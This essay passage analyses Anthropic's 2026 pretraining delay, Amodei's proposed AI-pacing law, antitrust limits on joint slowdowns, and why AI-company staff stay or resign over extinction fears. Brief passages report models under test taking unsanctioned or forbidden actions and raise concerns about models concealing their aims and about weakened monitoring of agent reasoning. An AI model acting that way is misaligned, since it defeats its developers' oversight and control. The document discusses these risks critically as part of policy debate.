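Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, as telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." In one sample week, safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's research computing. That share is low for a company that justifies building powerful models partly by the need to study them, though the week may not have been typical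 and some safety research needs little computing power.

In its October prospectus, alongside the warning about existential risk, Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow it down against competitors. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also found that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors therefore learned that Anthropic's success required something very close to what Amodei had warned about a month earlier. Amodei distinguishes the two by whether people stay involved, and has called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor alone.

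Anthropic has already gone some way towards automating its research. In November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's most demanding recommendations apply once a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR used a later period for comparison and measured the company's progress rather than what a single model could do, so its finding does not prove that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, though the threshold is probably not far away.

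Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Its founders have some protection from shareholders, whom a chief executive might cite as a reason for not slowing down. Mowshowitz explains that the founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors who dislike a delay can sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reward its staff, but they cannot outvote the founders.

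### The essay of 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

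He also described other measures:

- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls the wait experimental, and it does not apply to safety research.
- Anthropic has moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A hundred people would be about 2% of its staff.
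- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and limited its own employees' use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company.

Amodei then set out five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the Democrats, who were more open to regulation, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. The principles would work as follows:

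1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. The government would control the pace of AI, either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking more capable models until safeguards improve. Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

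He wants this law to be a minimum that individual states can exceed. He added that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It may have little effect, because the company's researchers can still use the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Even the longer wait might not achieve much. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

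### What could make Anthropic stop

Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI. His statement goes further than version 3.0 because it makes no exception for a close race, but he gave no test that would show when his belief was wrong.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* considers what the evidence might be. Anthropic had relied on three separate arguments for a model's safety: that it could not do great harm, that it had no tendency to try, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Its leaders would therefore need to see two or three of these arguments fail at once. The first gets weaker as models become more capable. There is already some evidence against the second. Freedom Bunker reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

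Amodei could accept all this and still believe in safe AI, since a fault in one model does not prove that every later model will share it. A developer could sincerely expect the next safety method to work after many others had failed, because failing to solve a problem does not prove that it has no solution. Groves set a similarly high standard of evidence for giving up his belief in a German bomb. A more useful condition would name a result and a deadline. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training more capable models if a model concealed its aims in tests and researchers had not corrected the cause within six months.

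Amodei's statement also leaves out a harder case, in which AI is dangerous whoever builds it but less dangerous if Anthropic does. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that rapid AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then be taking a 20% risk of disaster, but stopping alone would seem worse because it would leave the world with a 40% risk. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have to stop only if its AI was as dangerous as everyone else's. Amodei's promise may therefore not apply to the situation he describes, in which the danger is serious but he thinks careful developers can reduce it.

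### The delay as evidence

The delay is better evidence than the promise because Anthropic gave something up without requiring a rival to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

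The delay looks smaller compared with the speed of Anthropic's research. Suppose the company now makes twice as much progress each week as it did a year ago. Even if all progress had stopped during the delay, which it did not, Anthropic would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

Outsiders also cannot check that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and was going to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The evaluators inside Anthropic could give a better answer by reporting how it used its computers during the delay, if the company let them publish their findings.

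Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. One of its two stated aims was to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, but would also have taken some of the company's most valuable property. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and gave protection against theft as the reason. A month later Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier and added alignment as a reason. The two explanations are compatible, but the change of emphasis makes it harder to know how much the fear of losing control of AI contributed.

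Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but restricted Mythos to organisations it had vetted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported the pause in general releases and also mentioned recent updates to both product lines.

Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, but they rose 15.9% on the day it appeared. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, by contrast, describes a hypothetical pause that costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its market value every day. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic little. But because the shares rose, Amodei has yet to show that he would hold back a model while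 the company's value was collapsing.

Anthropic set its own standard and will decide whether it has met it. If it publishes the standard and extends the delay after falling short, that will be strong evidence that the delay was sincere. If it starts pretraining in January and says only that it is satisfied, outsiders will know little more than they did in November.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

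Some critics think Anthropic's warnings mainly serve its business interests. In October 2025 David Sacks of the White House accused Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies get the government to regulate in their interests, for instance through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar objection to the November essay. He argued that regulating companies with armies of lawyers would let them write the rules and shut others out.

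Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected the charge of insincerity, writing that after years of judging companies' claims he thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller companies. According to Lawfare, California's and New York's AI safety laws have provisions that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups deny that this spares them extra burdens. Anthropic would also have to obey the law Amodei proposes, and a company that expects to fail unless AI can improve AI has a lot to lose from a compulsory wait of up to 90 days.

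Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that did not contain what Amodei now recommends. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. He thinks Anthropic's lobbying fits a company that wants to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

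Sacks thinks Anthropic frightens people to get strict rules, but Bullock thinks it praises strict rules while working for weak ones. Bullock's accusation is easier to test. He suggested writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities, so the new Congress may soon show whether Bullock is right.

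Anthropic's leaders could also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still be biased about how to address the danger. Someone who has built a company on careful development might easily come to believe that the best law is one that lets careful companies continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to that approach whatever the motive. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so if regulators approve models one by one, companies may "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

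### Google, Meta and xAI

Amodei admits that Anthropic's position as a leading developer speeds up the whole field, but thinks it lets the company pull its rivals towards better practices. Mowshowitz objects that the company also pulls them into a race to superintelligence. The rivals' conduct in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of which effect was stronger.

Google did not slow its releases. Freedom Bunker counted four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

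Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told AI companies to police themselves without asking for anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, and that Zuckerberg had implied the industry did not need a general slowdown. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but it does not address Anthropic's worry about what happens when one company delays and the others do not.

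Elon Musk of xAI responded to Amodei's first essay by posting "Dario is right", according to ANI. His company also signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither the post nor the accord obliged xAI to slow down.

These companies had their own reasons for caution. Daily Sabah reports that since July, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed cases of models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. OpenAI came closest to following Anthropic, but its pauses had begun before Amodei's first essay and came after its own incidents. Chinese developers kept going too. On 4 November Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

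### Competition law and a joint slowdown

If all these companies would prefer a slower race, they might agree to one. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that two firms may stop when each can see that the other has. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes how this could work. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the danger, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

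Such an arrangement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between American competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to postpone new products are agreeing not to compete. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

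Such agreements are legally suspect because companies can use them to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without a trial. AI companies that agreed to slow down might similarly work less on safety, or use the agreement to keep out newcomers.

Checking compliance would add to the legal risk, because each company would want to know what its rivals were training and when they planned to release it. Competitors who exchange such information can face an investigation even if they never discuss prices.

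None of this prevents a company from pausing alone, as Anthropic did, or from announcing the pause in the hope that others will follow. Courts generally distinguish between companies that act alike independently and companies that agree to do so. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. Amodei's proposals would largely avoid the legal problem, because the government would set the waiting period and decide when to block a model, so companies would not need an agreement with each other.

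## Staff who expect a catastrophe and stay, and those who leave

Competition law may keep AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, but an employee can stop alone by resigning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had helped to build the kind of system he was warning about, having spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

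According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic's staff are the clearer example of people knowingly building systems they recognise as dangerous.

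### What staff say about the risk

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, so "could" might mean 1% or 50%. He told CNN that current models could not cause extinction. He feared recursive self-improvement that people could not supervise.

Within 90 minutes, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post and others from that week. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal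 extinction was, but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

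These people are not a representative sample of AI company staff. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The people who replied to Coxon on X also selected themselves, and colleagues who thought the risk was negligible had little reason to reply. But some equally worried people may have kept quiet to protect their jobs.

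In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general, rather than company staff, about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 18%. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, so this sample may be skewed too. Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are close to the survey's median, although the questions differ. Irving's is well above it.

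### Why they stay

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He was explaining the companies' behaviour, but employees have their own reasons.

Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Anthropic's founders argued for doing safety work inside a company partly because it gives researchers access to the most capable models. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that most safety work at these companies makes it possible, or respectable, to build more powerful models, and leaves the hard problems unsolved. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Both objections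 are about the average effect of such work, so they would not apply to a researcher whose results could show that a particular model was unsafe, provided the company would then hold it back.

Others stay to influence their employers. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the week Coxon left. She suggested that people who remained should ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. There is some evidence that they have leverage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. Greg Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI attributed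 its policy changes to what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources also mentioned the political backlash against AI.

Trust in colleagues is another reason to stay. Hubinger, for example, says that Anthropic is trying its best. This is probably the least reliable of the reasons. Participants in the lawsuit experiment adopted their own side's view of what was fair after only reading a file about strangers, and an employee judging people she works with every day is likely to be more biased.

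Many staff also believe the work would continue without them. Coxon anticipated this argument when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

### Whether one researcher can be replaced

Companies fill most jobs quickly, since many people want to work for them. But a replacement may be less capable, and the company then loses the difference. Suppose a researcher speeds up her company's progress by 1% and the next best candidate would speed it up by 0.8%. If she leaves, the company slows down by about 0.2%.

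The best researchers seem to be hard to replace. Curi reports that in 2025 companies offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No company would pay that much for someone it could easily replace. But part of the pay may be for keeping a researcher away from a competitor, so her departure slows the whole field only if she stops doing such work altogether.

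One researcher's departure can slow AI research slightly even if everybody else stays. The experiment with the mice doesn't show that a single refusal is pointless in AI research, because it had a threshold that AI research lacks. A refusal in the experiment achieved nothing unless seven other people refused as well.

The small effect of one person's leaving is also a weaker excuse for staying than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving would cost a researcher $5 million and reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Her own life would be hardly any safer, so a selfish person would stay. But with about 8 billion people alive, she would save an expected 8,000 lives, at a cost of $625 each. To justify staying, someone who cares about everyone would therefore have to think that leaving would make no difference at all, or that she does more good where she is.

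The replaceability argument also applies to good work. If another engineer would do the same harm in an employee's place, another safety researcher might do the same good in Nanda's. An employee who says that a replacement would do the same harm but lack her good influence should be able to explain why. One possible explanation is that companies compete harder for people who improve models than for people who question them, so a cautious employee's successor might be less cautious.

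OpenAI's history gives this some support. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, whom it no longer trusted as chief executive. 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, and he returned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that four safety-minded employees apparently did not sign: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. All four had left by May 2024, and OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The letter shows that staff can overrule a company's directors when nearly all of them act together.

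### Pay, status and the risk of speaking

AI companies usually award shares that employees earn over several years, so someone who resigns early gives up part of them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would gladly destroy his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would too. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that exchange. He can only choose between keeping his job and making a sacrifice whose effect is uncertain and probably much smaller. Employees who sell shares could donate the money to safety research, and large donations would be better evidence than a post that they would give up wealth for safety.

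Kokotajlo said that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up shares in the company so that he would be free to criticise it.

Anthropic tries to find out how much job candidates care about money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that interviewers ask them how they would feel if the company's shares became worthless. One candidate said he would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may discourage people who only want to get rich, but candidates share such questions online, so it may also select people who have learned what to say.

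People who leave lose money, colleagues, and the standing that comes from working on the best models. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that working long hours among equally well-paid people distorts employees' judgment about safety. Someone who spends all day with colleagues who have decided to stay may find it harder to see leaving as a reasonable choice.

Speaking up can also be risky. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing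 the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought the reasons the researchers reported being given were probably pretexts. Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the breach was. Even if the dismissals were fair, its silence may discourage other employees from talking to outside investigators, since they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

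### Yudkowsky and Soares on incentives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept that staff stay partly because each of them gains by staying, even if everyone loses. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, describes an OpenAI researcher who expects OpenAI to destroy the world with or without him, and Google to do so if OpenAI closes. Meanwhile, he earns a high salary. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things".

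They put more weight on ordinary human error. Inventors have often killed or poisoned themselves with their own inventions. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with a product he insisted was safe. Neither man thought he was trading his health for money.

But many AI developers admit the danger, so Yudkowsky and Soares need more than self-deception. They offer several further explanations:

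- People in AI have got used to enormous risks. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange estimates of catastrophe above 10%.
- Developers are too hopeful about their own plans, as people often are about a first project.
- Some of them accept the arguments for catastrophe without feeling that it will happen to them and their families.
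- People who really expected superintelligence to kill everyone did not start AI companies, so the founders are those who persuaded themselves it would be all right.

Professionals can get used to a risk, as anaesthetists did. For more than twenty years they accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 patients, which was good by the medical standards of the time. Simple monitoring standards in the 1980s then helped reduce the rate about a hundredfold. The comparison is limited because AI developers have no past catastrophes to count, whereas anaesthetists could count deaths.

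Yudkowsky and Soares say much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, but Coxon's account fits their third explanation. He had worked on pretraining for years among colleagues who discussed extinction, and described his decision to leave as "a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped". The explanation fits Thomas less well. He said that he and his colleagues were truly scared, yet he was still working at Anthropic, so feeling the danger evidently isn't always enough to make someone leave, though it may be necessary for some people.

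### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, AI company staff issued an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), they urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. Nolan describes the request more narrowly, as a call for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Someone could want the government to have these tools without wanting it to use them immediately.

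Employees have good reasons to address such a letter to the government rather than to their employers. A law could bind every American developer at once. It would also avoid the antitrust risk that the companies feared, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to The New York Times. Asking for a law is also safer for employees than accusing their managers of recklessness. But addressing the government holds employers less responsible than it should. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop without waiting for anyone.

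OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that summer. It is hard to attribute the pauses to the letter, because Altman had announced a pause in training the day before ABC7's report and had blamed it on the Hugging Face attack. The government responded more weakly, with the voluntary White House accord.

### What changed after Coxon left

After Coxon resigned, other staff quoted his posts when they added their own warnings. One of his posts had 24 million views and Hubinger's reply had 40 million, according to Zeteo's copies. Joseph Rotblat could not influence his colleagues in this way when he left Los Alamos, because he had to hide his reasons. Six AI workers also told The New York Times that staff were urging executives to pause development.

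His effect on the companies' decisions is much less certain. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI four days after the resignation, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. But concern was already growing. Jakub Pachocki had called for slower development two days before Coxon left, and Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that, hours before the resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. Amodei may also have been working on his 3,800-word essay for some time.

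The resignation did not settle the argument inside the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays a later Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks had said in September that concern rose with seniority. Both accounts could be true, because an executive can be very worried and still release a model.

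An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. If so, a public resignation should lead more people to turn down job offers or leave, and companies would have to pay more to replace them. The companies have those figures for the months before and after September 2026, and could use them to show whether Coxon made any difference.
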